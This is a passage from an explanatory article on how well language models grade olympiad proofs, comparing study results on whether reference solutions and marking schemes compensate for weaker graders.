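A more recent study found much less benefit for weaker graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points, which gave them 48 solutions.

One problem asks for a proof about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n. The last of the seven points requires proving that nᵏ has at most k digits, which takes one line, since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ. In an example of the method, the faulty solution copies the correct one but omits that line, so it deserves 6 points.

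The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 6-point difference counts 36 times as much as a 1-point difference. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other. The best result for any ordinary grader was 0.53 without aids and 0.69 with the reference and marking scheme, both after averaging 16 attempts. The table shows the average kappa of single attempts for some of the graders.

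| Grader | No aid | Reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 0.07 | 0.23 |
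| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Here GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B fail all three tests. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the aids and Qwen3-8B got worse, while GPT-5 and the reasoning versions of DeepSeek improved, so the gap between the two groups widened. These differences are large, though small ones in the table mean little because it covers only 48 solutions to six problems.

The DeepSeek results are particularly informative because they compare each model with reasoning on and off, which leaves its stored knowledge the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.29 without reasoning when its prompt included a complete solution and a marking scheme, and 0.46 with reasoning and neither aid. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the same pattern, so for these proofs the aids were a poor substitute for reasoning.

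#### Why the aids misled some graders

Four graders in the table did worse with the aids than without them. Ospanov and colleagues discuss three of these, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5, and attribute the drop to the models' smaller size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 is very large.

Their examples are more convincing. One problem involves sharing a circle of cupcakes among several people. The correct proof uses Hall's theorem to match people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes. One faulty solution, which deserved 0, matched people to single cupcakes instead, so nothing that followed was valid. Without aids, Kimi-K2.5 listed six major faults and gave this solution an average of 0.7 points, but with the aids it gave 7 points in all 16 attempts.

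GPT-5-mini made a different mistake on the same problem. With the scheme, it identified the first step as incorrect and gave no points for it. It then gave partial credit for two later steps, even though it had just written that they relied on the incorrect one. Its average score rose from 0.75 to 5.6.

A marking scheme describes what a correct proof looks like, but a faulty proof can resemble one by containing all the right terms in the right order. A grader without a scheme has to consider the proof as a whole. A scheme divides the grade into separate decisions, so a grader using one can forget that an early error invalidates what comes later.

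Taking a majority vote over many attempts doesn't fix this, because the attempts tend to make the same mistake. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the grader argue for each possible score from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments, with more attempts for the promising scores. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from 0.30 to 0.57, higher than any unaided grader's. A better procedure can therefore make up for some of the missing ability, although this one needs many calls to the model.

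#### Training a grader to use the aids

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. When the model had the aids and reasoning was switched off, its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Without the aids, it rose only from 0.06 to 0.07. Training apparently taught the model to use a reference and scheme but did little to improve its ability to check a proof without them.

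The aided kappa of 0.35 is probably too optimistic, because the training data included other faulty solutions to the six test problems. When the researchers left those problems out of training, it was 0.23. Much of the gain also came from the model giving lower scores in general. It gave 3.2 points too many on average before training and 0.3 too many afterwards.

The same untrained 9B model did far better on the proofs from Ma and colleagues' study, where its kappa was 0.47 without aids and 0.70 with them. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.80 on the same proofs. The 9B model with aids easily beat the 27B model without them, which passes the third test. The larger model still gained more from the aids, so the gap between the two widened. Whether an aid can replace ability therefore depends on the proofs as well as the grader.

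### When can an aid stand in for ability?

One explanation is that an aid supplies knowledge but not the ability to use it. A grader needs little ability to compare a short answer with a reference, but much more to compare a long proof with one, especially if the proof takes a different route from the reference.

If this is right, the same grader should do much better on short answers than on proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the final answers in 800 responses to olympiad-level problems against the correct answers, and it disagreed with human graders on 9 of them. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, the same model with both aids came within one point of the experts' scores only 63% of the time.

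*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison because it uses the same prompt for both kinds of task. Qwen3-30B-A3B labeled outputs as correct or incorrect, with and without a rubric. On problems with a final answer, the rubric raised precision (the share of accepted outputs that are right) from 60% to 92%, presumably because it let the model check the answer. On proofs, the rubric raised precision only from 23% to 24%, while a stricter prompt without a rubric reached 58%.

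The planted errors don't quite fit this explanation, though. The solutions containing them follow the reference almost line by line, so they should have been easy to compare with it, yet the aids helped the weaker graders little or not at all. A better explanation is that an aid can replace ability when resemblance to the reference is good evidence that an output is right. This is nearly always true of a final answer, but it may not be true of a proof, because a wrong proof can look almost the same as the reference and a right one can look completely different. In both cases the grader has to follow the argument itself, and the aid only shows it what to look for.

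This would also explain why weaker graders benefited more on Ma and colleagues' proofs. Models wrote those proofs without seeing the reference, so a bad one would often lack the steps in the scheme altogether, and a grader can notice their absence without much mathematical skill. The two sets of proofs also differ in other ways, such as how widely the scores vary, which affects kappa. A fairer test would be to plant errors in proofs that don't follow the reference and compare the results for the same problems.

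Other results from Luong and colleagues suggest that proof grading is difficult for models without aids. On IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 proofs, the best of five unaided graders put only 54% into the right one of four categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 44%. But with a reference and grading guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 14 models average scores that correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with those of human experts.

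The difference doesn't measure the value of the aids, because each correlation is based on averages over 30 problems. If a grader's scores are typically off by 2 points in random directions, the average of 30 scores is typically off by only about 0.4. If it gives every model one point too many, the correlation doesn't change. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. When Luong and colleagues looked at individual verdicts, they found that their grader sometimes missed major logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, which are the cases where resemblance to the reference is misleading.

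Training may give a small model some of the ability it lacks. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 5,000 proofs that experts marked as correct or incorrect. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on them gave the right verdict 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5. Two experts judging the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

Part of that model's accuracy may come from superficial clues. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes was right on 65% of the corpus's test proofs, more than GPT-4.1 judged correctly. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that used dashes to separate sections happened to write more correct proofs. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the corpus, its precision rose from 23% to 54% on a harder set of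 proofs but hardly changed on final-answer problems. They suspect it mainly learned to recognise badly justified proofs, not to check the mathematics.

After this training, though, the rubric raised precision on the harder proofs by about 6 points, compared with less than 2 before. This fits the idea that a grader needs some ability of its own to benefit from an aid, although a model trained with rubrics in its prompt did worse, at 40%.

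People still check the results when accuracy matters. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of language models graded the solutions first. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand because such graders have known biases.
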